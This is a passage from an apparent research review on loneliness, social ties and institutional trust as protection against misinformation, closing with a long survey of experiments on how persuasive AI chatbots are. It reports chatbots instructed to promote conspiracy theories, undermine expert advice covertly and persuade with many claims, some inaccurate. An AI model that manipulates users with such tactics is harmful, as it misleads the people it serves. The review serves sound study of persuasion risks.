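The researchers then compared each person with that person's own average. People who felt lonelier than usual in one survey were not more conspiracy-minded than usual in the next, and a rise in conspiracy belief did not predict later loneliness. The researchers could have missed small effects, and in Germany the more conspiracy-minded participants were more likely to drop out. Loneliness may also matter only when it lasts for years, which would fit the Norwegian results. But a third factor, such as poverty or a suspicious temperament, could make some people both lonely and receptive to conspiracy theories.

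Experiments haven't settled whether loneliness makes people more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Bertlich and colleagues cite one in which remembering a lonely time made participants feel lonelier but no more inclined to believe such theories, and another in which excluding people did increase these beliefs. Remembering loneliness for a few minutes is a weak substitute for years of it, and exclusion also threatens people's sense of control, which may explain the increase. There is also some evidence that conspiracy beliefs damage relationships. People whose relatives or friends took up the QAnon conspiracy theory reported that the relationship had deteriorated.

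Even if loneliness leads to conspiracy beliefs, it may not make people easier to persuade. Lonely people might simply come across more conspiracy theories, perhaps because they spend more time online. These surveys compare the beliefs of lonely and less lonely people, but none tested whether the same argument would change one group's beliefs more than the other's.

### Isolation and fraud

Fraud is closer to a chatbot conversation in that the persuader often deals with the target alone, by telephone or message. Bryan James, Patricia Boyle and David Bennett questioned 639 older Americans for *Correlates of Susceptibility to Scams in Older Adults Without Dementia* (2014). Those with less social support scored higher on a five-item measure of susceptibility, as did those with lower cognitive scores and less financial and health literacy. The measure relied on participants' own accounts of things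 like how they handle sales calls, and did not record whether anyone had defrauded them.

*Exposed to Scams* (2019), by Marguerite DeLiema and colleagues, surveyed about 1,400 people in the United States and Canada who had reported a scam to a consumer organisation. Roughly half had never engaged with the scammer, and just under a quarter had lost money. Loneliness was more common among those who had lost money. Everyone surveyed had encountered a scam, so differences in who was targeted don't fully explain this result. But losing money can itself leave someone ashamed and withdrawn, and the survey excludes people who never report scams.

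Aaron Lim and colleagues (2023) questioned a small group of adults over 50 every two weeks to try to establish the order of events. When someone reported more trouble than usual in their relationships, their vulnerability to financial exploitation tended to be higher two weeks later. The study measured trouble in relationships rather than the number of them, and the outcome was again a questionnaire score. Still, it suggests a risk that a count of friends would miss, since a person with plenty of family may have nobody they want to ask about an investment during a quarrel.

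### Findings that depend on other people's presence

*Perceived Social Presence Reduces Fact-Checking* (2017), by Youjung Jun, Rachel Meng and Gita Johar, reports eight experiments in which participants judged ambiguous claims and could have them checked. According to Columbia Business School's summary, people checked less when they encountered the claims in a group setting. Johar told HealthDay (2017) that "the mere presence of others lowers our guard", though checking less does not necessarily mean believing more. Prompting people to be vigilant just beforehand increased checking.

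On this evidence, someone alone with a chatbot might fact-check claims more than someone scrolling through a busy feed. But the experiments studied the presence of other people, so it is unclear whether a talkative chatbot feels enough like company to have the same effect.

Like-minded friends may make people more resistant to persuasion even when those friends are absent. Visser and Mirabile found this resistance in telephone interviews, where friends were presumably not listening. *Social Constraint and Self‐Doubt* (Levitan, 2018) used a survey experiment to examine why networks have this influence, and found strong support for social constraint, the pressure to keep one's attitudes similar to those of one's friends. People usually answer surveys alone too, so the pressure may work because they know they will see those friends again.

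Visser and Mirabile's laboratory results are less reassuring on this point. According to Robison and colleagues, the students knew in advance that they would talk with the others, and may have stayed close to the group's view because they expected to have to justify their own. The views also had this effect only when they came from fellow group members, and not when the researchers attributed them to participants in an earlier study.

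The findings on corrections are the hardest to apply to chatbots, because friends can only correct a claim they know about. The Twitter users in Margolin and colleagues' study could correct a claim because they could read it, and Druckman and Nelson's groups discussed campaign finance because the researchers told them to. A friend's advice about a scam likewise depends on the target mentioning it. People may be least likely to raise a subject when their friends could help most. Eaton and colleagues describe a study in which people whose friends were divided over abortion were less willing to display their own view, for example by wearing a badge. If people are similarly reluctant to mention what a chatbot told them, friends who disagree with it may never hear of it.

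## Surveys and country comparisons of institutional trust

People who trust news media, science and government can check a false claim against what these institutions publish, even when they are alone. This is the main reason to think that such trust protects people from misinformation. A widow who rarely sees anyone, for example, may still read the local paper. An election office publishes its tallies whether or not anybody asks, while a friend can correct a false claim only after hearing about it. The evidence comes mostly from surveys, and some of it compares countries.

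### Resilient countries

Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020), in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, treated resilience as a property of a society. In a resilient country, disinformation reaches few citizens, and those it reaches are less inclined to support or share it. They expected seven conditions to weaken resilience: a polarised society, populist politics, low trust in news media, weak public broadcasters, audiences scattered across many outlets, a large advertising market and heavy use of social media. They argued that people who distrust established media turn to alternative outlets, some of which carry false stories. The advertising market matters because made-up stories earn money from clicks, so a large audience gives people more reason to write them.

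One study scored Western democracies on seven conditions for resilience and grouped similar countries together. Canada and eleven countries in northern and western Europe formed a resilient group with fairly high media trust and strong public broadcasters. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a less resilient group. The United States was the most vulnerable country and was in a group of its own.

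These groups reflect the seven conditions, not how much disinformation people saw. To connect the two, Humprecht and her colleagues used a survey asking whether people had come across completely made-up stories in the past week. Media trust, social media use and market size each predicted the answers, and the seven indicators together accounted for 83% of the variation between countries. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because, with only 18 countries, seven random variables would account for about 41% on average, before the usual correction for the number of indicators.

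Self-reported exposure is also a doubtful measure. As Humprecht and colleagues point out, people who believe a false story won't report having seen one. The opposite mistake is also likely, because someone who thinks journalists lie may count accurate reports as made-up. That would make distrustful countries look more exposed even if their news were no worse. When the researchers instead used experts' ratings of disinformation from governments and parties, the indicators accounted for 40% of the variation, and media trust no longer predicted it.

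### From countries to individuals

Even a perfect correlation between countries would not show that a trusting person is harder to mislead than a distrustful person in the same country. Suppose that 80% of people in one country trust the news media. If 25% of them and 20% of everyone else believe a false claim, 24% of the country believes it. In another country, only 30% trust the media, and 55% of them and 50% of everyone else believe the claim, or about 52% overall. The false belief is less than half as common in the first country, yet within each country the people who trust the media are slightly more likely to hold it.

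A claim could rarely circulate in a trusting country, which would protect everyone there, including people who trust nobody. Drawing conclusions about individuals from differences between groups is called the ecological fallacy. Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie (2022) apply the national framework to individuals in *Complicating the Resilience Model*, and they warn that doing so risks this fallacy.

*The sharing of disinformation in cross-national comparison* (Humprecht, Esser and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys from six countries. Heavy social media use, use of alternative media and support for populist parties were linked to people's willingness to spread disinformation across countries, but other factors differed by country. Boulianne and her co-authors note that the United Kingdom was the only country where people who trusted news media more were less willing to spread disinformation.

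A survey in February 2021 covered 6,068 people in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and France. People who trusted the national news media more had heard of more of the five false stories about COVID-19 in the survey, such as the claim that the vaccine sterilises women. They were also more likely to say they had ever shared misinformation. In every country but Canada, the odds of saying so were about a quarter higher for each extra point on a five-point trust scale. The United Kingdom was the only country where people with more trust reported seeing less misinformation about the pandemic.

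These results do not support the idea that media trust by itself makes people resilient, but they also do not show that trust makes people gullible. The survey asked whether people knew of each false story, not whether they believed it, and they may have heard of it from a report debunking it. People can also admit to sharing misinformation only after they learn that it was false, perhaps from a newspaper they trust.

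### Trust and belief in false claims

Surveys that measure belief more directly fit the protective account better. A Dutch study, *Trust in institutions and misinformation susceptibility both independently explain vaccine skepticism*, measured how well people distinguished true from false news, so participants could not score well by doubting everything. Those with more trust in political and health institutions did better, though the correlations were small to modest after adjustment for age, education, income and other differences.

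*Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 67 studies with nearly 1.5 million observations in total. It found small to moderate correlations between political trust and several outcomes, including vaccination, compliance with public health rules and belief in conspiracy theories.

Single surveys vary much more. *Vaccine Hesitancy during the Coronavirus Pandemic in South Tyrol, Italy* reports weak correlations between trust and conspiracy belief in a representative sample. *Looking for Ties with Secret Agendas During the Pandemic* reports stronger correlations in Belgium and France between trust and a general tendency to see conspiracies. *Conspiracy Theories, Trust in Science, and Knowledge*, a survey of 363 people in Cyprus, reports the strongest correlation of the three. The last column below converts each correlation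 into the percentage of the less trusting half who would be above the median for conspiracy belief if both traits followed bell curves. With no correlation, it would be 50%.

| Place | Trust in | Correlation with conspiracy belief | Less trusting half above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Tyrol | Media | −0.13 | 54% |
| South Tyrol | Institutions | −0.21 | 57% |
| Belgium | Medical staff | −0.08 | 53% |
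| Belgium | Medical and scientific institutions | −0.43 | 64% |
| Belgium | Political institutions | −0.57 | 69% |
| Cyprus | Science | −0.77 | 78% |

Part of the variation probably comes from overlap between the questions. Someone who agrees that the government is hiding where the virus came from has more or less said that they don't trust it. *Validity testing of the conspiratorial thinking and anti-expert sentiment scales* notes that trust in an institution is tightly linked to belief in conspiracy theories about it. A very strong correlation may therefore mean that the questions measured nearly the same thing.

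Trust in medical staff, by contrast, was almost unrelated to seeing conspiracies in Belgium, and in France the correlation was 0.01. So people who reject what the health ministry publishes might still listen to a nurse.

None of these correlations shows that trust came first. *Conspiracy Theories and Institutional Trust*, by Mari, Gil de Zúñiga and colleagues, studies the opposite direction, in which conspiracy beliefs reduce trust. The validity study just mentioned offers some support for this, citing evidence that merely encountering a conspiracy claim lowers trust in government institutions, even ones unrelated to the claim. People may therefore be distrustful because they have already encountered a lot of misinformation.

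Money worries could also produce both distrust and conspiracy belief. *The mediating effect of institutional trust* (Adamus, Ballová Mikušková and colleagues, 2024) combined Slovak surveys, data from 17 European countries and earlier results, covering 50,340 people in total. People who felt financially insecure tended to trust institutions less and to believe more conspiracy theories. In one survey of 1,682 Slovaks, people whose financial anxiety was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.12 standard deviations higher on conspiracy belief, and lower trust statistically accounted for 0.07 of that 0.12. This calculation assumes that distrust leads to conspiracy belief, but the same figures could arise if conspiracy belief led to distrust.

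### Trust in unreliable institutions

Surveys usually measure how much people trust an institution, but not whether it deserves that trust. Suppose someone accepts whatever a health agency says about ten disputed claims. He ends up with one false belief if the agency is right about nine of them, but six if it is right about four. In the second case, more trust would only make him surer of his false beliefs.

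Devine and his colleagues found that during the pandemic, trust in President Trump was associated with less vaccination and compliance, and with more belief in conspiracy theories, whereas political trust in general was associated with less belief in them. They argue that people use trust as a shortcut when they lack information, so its consequences depend on what the trusted person or body tells them.

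Trust in news media has the same weakness. Dragomir, Rúas-Araújo and Horowitz report in *Beyond online disinformation* that traditional outlets in many European countries spread disinformation, often under the government's direction. In *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies*, Peißker, Cowburn and Klinger extended the national framework to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. They found that the relationship between media trust and resilience depends on media capture, meaning how far governments or their allies control the press. Where the ruling party runs the evening news, viewers who distrust it may be better informed than those who don't. Adamus and colleagues also acknowledge that distrust can be rational where institutions work badly.

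### What carries over to a private chat

Several of the national conditions protect people by keeping false stories from reaching them or by getting corrections to them. A chatbot conversation weakens both kinds of protection. A small advertising market may discourage people from writing false stories in Danish, but a chatbot that can argue in English can usually argue in Danish at little extra cost. A broadcaster with a large audience can rebut a widely heard rumour, but not a claim that a chatbot composed for one user, unless many users get the same one. What people have learned from good public broadcasting should protect them better against a chatbot, since they can recall it during the conversation. All this is inference, because the framework predates today's chatbots.

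Institutional trust could help an individual by giving them another source to check an AI's claims against. The man who asked about the council election can look up the official ward totals at midnight, when the friend who worked at the polling station is asleep. If he trusts the election office, he has a reason to look up the totals and believe them. He still has to think of checking, and the office must have published something on the disputed point.

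He might also dismiss the chatbot just because it contradicts the election office. But a chatbot can also quote the office, accurately or not. If it cites an invented audit by election officials, his trust in them makes its argument more convincing. If the official account is true and the chatbot defends it, his trust should help the chatbot persuade him. Low trust can hinder this kind of correction, as it did for one participant in the debunking transcripts.

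Trust in institutions might make people harder to persuade when a chatbot argues against the official account and easier to persuade when it argues for that account. An experiment that averaged results across both cases could find no relationship between trust and persuasion, even if trust made a large difference in each.

People who trust large, established organisations might also extend that trust to a chatbot made by one. It is just as plausible that people who distrust officials would welcome a chatbot because they see it as an outsider with no stake in the matter.

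### An assistant that argues against experts

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested a chatbot that cast doubt on experts' advice. In the study, 407 people in the United Kingdom read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4. As the researchers had instructed, it argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, without openly disagreeing with them. Afterwards, participants made the budget decision and rated their confidence again.

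Average confidence in the experts fell from 67 to 60. Of the 291 people who first approved the budget, 166 (57%) later rejected it, while only 11 of the 116 who first rejected it later approved it. Confidence fell most, by about 11 points, among people who talked to a plain version of the assistant that neither praised them nor referred to their work and hobbies.

The experiment had no control group, so some participants might have changed their minds just from thinking about the budget again. The assistant also ended its answers by encouraging people to re-evaluate the budget, shortly before the researchers asked them to do so. Still, changes unrelated to the assistant's arguments probably would not have gone so heavily in one direction.

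The result is harder to apply to real experts. Participants had known of the experts in the experiment for only a few minutes and had nothing to lose by ignoring them, whereas a patient may have years of experience with a doctor. Both sides also offered only opinions, with no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant made anyone's decision worse. It does show that people can reject experts' advice while keeping a fair amount of confidence in them. Average confidence was still 60 when two-thirds of participants rejected the budget.

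Yazan and colleagues did not measure trust in government, science or the media, and the large surveys of institutional trust did not include conversations with a chatbot. Neither the study nor the surveys can show whether institutional trust changes the persuasion effect. A direct test would measure trust first, then randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues for the official account, one that argues against it, or a neutral chat. It would then estimate how trust changes the effect separately for each direction of argument.

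The closest measure of general trust in the Harborview experiment is agreeableness, a personality trait measured with two questions, one of them about being "generally trusting". More agreeable people trusted the assistant more but were less likely to reject the experts' budget. The first result fits the idea that general trust extends to chatbots, and the second fits the idea that trusting people keep siding with experts. However, the associations were small, and trusting people in general is not the same as trusting a ministry.

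Participants who considered the assistant honest and unbiased lost more confidence in the experts. But the researchers asked about trust in the assistant only after the conversation, so these participants may have come to think well of it because it had persuaded them. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to consider the assistant less honest and more biased, yet they were more likely to reject the budget, as the assistant had argued they should.

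## Experiments on how persuasive chatbots are, and when

In most experiments on AI persuasion, a participant rates a political statement, chats alone with a language model for about ten minutes, and then rates the statement again. The second rating is usually around 10 points closer to the model's position, on a 0–100 scale, than it would have been after a neutral chat. The participants' friends aren't involved, so these experiments can't show whether friends protect people from persuasion. But they do show how large a change friends would have to prevent or undo, what makes the change larger, and how much of it remains months later.

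### Conversations and written messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and their colleagues had British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a set position. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges over nine minutes. The average persuasion effect was 9.4 points.

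The project consisted of three studies, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. The abstract gives the total, 76,977, which the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* rounds to nearly 77,000. Other reports give about 42,000 people. Many people took part in more than one study, and the supplement to the published paper gives 42,357 people, counting each account on Prolific, the website that recruited participants, only once. Repeat participants don't bias the average effect, because each study assigned them at random again, but the results come from far fewer people than the abstract suggests.

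Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking to it. The conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5, which the researchers report as advantages of 41% and 52%. (The 6.1-point effect they report for GPT-4o's message would make the first figure 48%.) So a leaflet could have achieved about two-thirds of the chatbot's effect, and friends might see a leaflet. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though its studies were smaller and could have missed a difference of 3 points.

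Knowing each other well ought to help friends persuade each other, and the British experiments tested whether personal information similarly helps a chatbot. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, education and party. This personalisation added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, so a chatbot evidently doesn't need personal information about someone to change their mind. The result doesn't show that knowing someone is of little use to a friend, because friends know much more about each other than a page of survey answers contains.

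The researchers also gave the models different strategies. One was to tell participants that other people, especially people similar or important to them, agreed with the position. Another was to present as many facts and as much evidence as possible. This worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be persuasive. The second-best strategy beat that simple instruction by 1.4 points, so appeals to what others think added at most 1.4 points. These appeals were necessarily vague because the model had no contact with the participant's friends.

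A model's training made a larger difference than personalisation. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. With the combinations of model, training and strategy that the researchers expected to work best, the effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. If friends halved the effect of such a chatbot, it would still be nearly as persuasive as the study's average chatbot was without that reduction.

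### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and their colleagues randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, and the team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbot had to stay polite, rely on facts and adapt its arguments to what the voter cared about.

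The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. In the United States, the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters on the other side by around 10 points. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, fact-based arguments worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities, although some of the claims in them were wrong.

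Lin and colleagues' comparison between countries can't show whether the American effect was smaller because of embeddedness or because voters already knew a lot about Trump. A likely Trump voter in 2024 probably had friends and relatives who were voting for him too, and like-minded friends seem to make people harder to persuade. Most Americans had also been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade, so a chatbot had little to add.

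The voters also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so these conversations were overt persuasion. Someone who has chosen to hear the case for a candidate may tell friends about it as a curiosity, but may not notice the same arguments as something to mention if they come up during help with a tax form.

### Chatbots against skilled people

In their 2026 comparison of chatbots with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most were about British policy questions, and the rest were about donating to Save the Children. Participants didn't know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament that had started with 1,154 people, elite debaters, and canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues,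 had about eight hours of paid research time and could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasion effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what it would have written in their place. They improved by about a point, which could be chance. The researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two studies, and none exceeded the AI's average.

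The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. The difference between them was then 0.0 points. The chatbot's advantage over clever people in these conversations therefore seems to depend on how much it can write in the time. Friends write at human speed too, so if the man's friend from the polling station argued with the chatbot in a group chat, she might run out of time even if she knew more than it did about the count.

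*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared persuasive messages by language models with messages by people, and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). This appears to contradict the findings above. The most likely explanation is that these earlier studies used weaker models and often single messages, where writing quickly is no advantage. A difference near zero also means that the models' messages worked about as well as people's, not that they had no effect.

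### The number of claims

The main explanation for these results is claim density, the number of checkable statements in a conversation. In the expert comparison, an unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion effects. In the British experiments with 707 issues, strategies that produced more claims also persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Costello and colleagues found that in dialogues about conspiracy theories, a chatbot did much worse when it had to argue without facts.

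Nobody knows why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about the claims. How much a friend could help may depend on which explanation is right. If a single argument persuaded someone, a friend who rebutted it would undo most of the effect. She could do less if the length of the list was persuasive, because rebutting three of 37 claims would leave 34 unanswered.

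Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the expert comparison, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). In the experiments with 707 issues, telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts made it more persuasive but cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

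Someone alone with a chatbot thus seems to struggle to tell true claims from false ones as they arrive. This is the best reason in these experiments to think other people could help, because a friend who has watched a count knows things the chatbot user can't work out from the text on the screen.

The claim-density account has several weak points. Researchers randomised the strategies, the models and the speed limit, but these changed more about the conversations than the number of claims. Thirteen groups is also a small sample for fitting a line. The increase that Hackenburg and colleagues report suggests that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet the slowed-down AI made 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. Either the debaters made better claims or something else about them made up for having fewer.

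Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, they told seven models either simply to persuade or to persuade by relying on information, the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments. The information instruction made the Claude and Grok models slightly more persuasive but OpenAI's much less so. GPT-5 moved about 20 in every 100 people to its side with the plain instruction, but only 11 with the information instruction.

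The same researchers had another model rate what the chatbots did in 4,790 conversations. Naming sources and figures was unrelated to how much people changed their minds. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and arguing against the participant had the strongest negative one. These are correlations, and a chatbot may suggest an action only once someone is already changing their mind. Still, a chatbot that proposes a next step and avoids open disagreement sounds more like a helpful friend than a debater, so persuasive chatbots may not all persuade by presenting many facts.

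### How long the effect lasts

Several teams surveyed their participants again. The table includes the tuition experiment from the framework study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues described earlier.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Tuition fees for undocumented immigrants | 5 weeks | 57% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
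| Lin and colleagues, voters | More than a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5% |

In the longest follow-up, 2,782 people rated the same policy statements again in September 2026. Among them, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Most of a single conversation's effect on someone's opinion therefore disappears within a year, even if nobody tries to reverse it.

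People seem to lose most of the change in opinion quickly and keep a small part of it for a long time. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the model, in which friends pull an opinion back by a fixed fraction each week. If an effect lost about 60% of its size in a month and kept shrinking at that rate, only around 1% would be left after five months. Hackenburg and colleagues found 14% left after five to ten months, and even the bottom of their confidence interval, 0.4 points, is about 3%. The comparison is rough because the follow-ups used different AI models and issues. The pattern would fit Friedkin and Johnsen's version, in which the chat partly resets a person's starting point and friends never pull them all the way back. It would fit equally well if most people forgot the conversation and a few were permanently convinced, and we can't tell which explanation is right from survey answers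 alone.

We also can't infer much from these figures about people who return to a chatbot every evening. A change of opinion that fades by 60% a month after one conversation could last if the person had a new conversation each week. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as something future experiments should test.

### Conspiracy theories, corrections and public posts

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American participants in total. In the first, described earlier, a chatbot with almost no safeguards argued for or against a conspiracy theory. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, was also persuasive. It raised belief by 11.9 points when told to promote the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when told to debunk it. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when told to promote the theory.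 GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite this instruction, so belief fell by 14 points.

Debunking was more likely to produce large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the group where the chatbot promoted the theory. Participants nonetheless rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and the conversation with it as more collaborative, probably because it agreed with something they already half believed.

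A correction reversed the effect of promotion in the second experiment too, lowering belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below its starting level. This gives reason to hope that friends can repair the damage, but the correction had advantages over a friend who later hears a half-remembered version of the conversation. It came immediately, began by telling people that the chatbot had deceived them, and drew on the earlier conversation to address each false claim.

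Checking individual claims may not be enough, either. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Promotion then raised belief by just 4.6 points, partly because the model often refused or argued against the theory. Debunking worked about as well as before. But in the experiment without safeguards, even the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations raised belief by 10.7 points. A chatbot can pick true facts that look suspicious together and leave out the ones that explain them. The man's friend might check everything he repeats to her about the fourth ward, find it all correct, and still have to explain why it doesn't mean anyone rigged the count.

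In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the percentage who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 points, and the percentage who would post against it rose by 22. Promotion had a much smaller effect on posting, although all three models had greatly increased private belief. The percentage willing to post in favour rose by almost 9 points with Claude and Grok, just short of statistical significance, and did not clearly change with Gemini.

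Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about spreading something that may be false because it could damage their reputation. The posts were imaginary, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the fear of looking foolish makes someone who believes a chatbot's false claim less likely to spread it. This protects the people around them but not the believer, who may be just as embarrassed to mention the claim to friends who could correct it.

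### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what 14,779 British adults did after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot asked them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. In the first study, about 13 more people in every 100 signed than among those who had a neutral chat, and in the second about 20 more did.

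In the first study, how much a chatbot changed people's opinions was almost unrelated to how much it increased signing, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second study, presenting facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Claim density therefore explains little about when a chatbot gets people to act.

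Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Embeddedness could therefore have opposite effects on opinions and actions, since having friends who all support a cause may make someone harder to talk out of it but easier to talk into signing something for it. The experiment didn't ask about friends, so this is a guess, but it is a reason to measure actions separately from opinions.

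People signed within minutes of the conversation, before they could have asked anyone they knew for advice. A signature still counts, and a charity keeps a donation, even if the person later changes their mind. In the expert comparison, a chatbot raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

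These decisions had low stakes, and most people's friends would approve of the cause. Transferring a large sum of money or deciding to stop taking a medicine takes longer and is harder to hide, so friends and family would have more chance to intervene. No experiment of this kind could ethically test whether they do.

### Arguing back

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes research in which Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung tested whether people are less likely to use the counterarguments they have when they talk with an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

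People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in trying to persuade a machine. In pilot studies, participants said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance, so they didn't bother to defend their own.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports similar evidence. Participants contradicted the persuader in 29% of conversations with language models and 39% of conversations with people. The human conversations came from only one of the four experiments, so other differences could have contributed. Stanford University (2025) reports work by Zakary Tormala and a colleague, Lu, in which people were more receptive to a message against their own view if they believed an AI had written it. They thought an AI was better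 informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

If this carries over to politics, it weakens one of the most promising ways for friends to protect someone. The man may remember what his friend told him about the observers at the count. He would bring it up with a human opponent, partly to win. With the chatbot he may just read on, and then he won't find out if its reply would have been weak. On the other hand, an argument can help him resist even if he doesn't voice it, and Tomaino's participants had no particular reason to care about exercise times.

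Believing that they are talking to an AI can't be the main reason people are persuaded by chatbots. Participants in the expert comparison didn't know what they were talking to, and the AI still did better than the experts. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which debunking worked whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. The quality of the explanation seems to have mattered more in that experiment than who gave it.

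People also don't regard every chatbot as neutral. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of messages, and it was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased. Someone whose friends all say that a chatbot favors the other political side might therefore resist it even when they use it alone. As in the experiment, they might resist it even when it is right.

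### Conditions the experiments share

Researchers paid nearly all these participants, which removes whatever protection people get from preferring to spend their time on something else. The expert comparison recruited in a four-hour window each day because participants had to be online at the same time as the human persuaders, so each day's sample excluded anyone who was out with friends during those hours. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never volunteer for such conversations may respond differently, and nobody knows whether those people have more or fewer friends than those who volunteer.

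The researchers also usually chose the topic and tended to avoid firmly held beliefs. For the first part of the experiments with 707 issues, they picked questions with moderate public support, so that opinions had room to move. In the expert comparison, the debaters voted for the positions they thought they could argue best. Participants in the conspiracy experiments chose their own theory, but they had to be unsure about it. These methods are unlikely to select a belief that someone's whole family shares. The typical effect of around 10 points therefore describes beliefs that are probably not very embedded, and may be too high for those that are. The main exception is the American presidential election, where the effects were smaller.

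The median conversation in the expert comparison lasted 14 minutes, longer than most people would give a political argument at home. If persuasion depends on the number of claims the chatbot makes, an interruption from a child or a friend after four minutes would reduce the effect, even if nobody mentioned politics. People who live alone have fewer such interruptions, so the experiments may resemble their circumstances more closely than other people's. The published effects would then be a better guide to how much chatbots persuade isolated people than connected ones.

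The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they wrote to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that text messages between friends can be unusually effective, and that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. The contest with debaters therefore doesn't show that a chatbot would beat a friend. People didn't know the chatbot either, and it isn't clear how its influence would change as they got to know it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), a model and human persuaders tried to talk people into particular answers in a quiz. The model was more persuasive overall, but its influence declined over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not. A quiz lasts only minutes, though, and a user who has confided in a chatbot for a year may trust it more.

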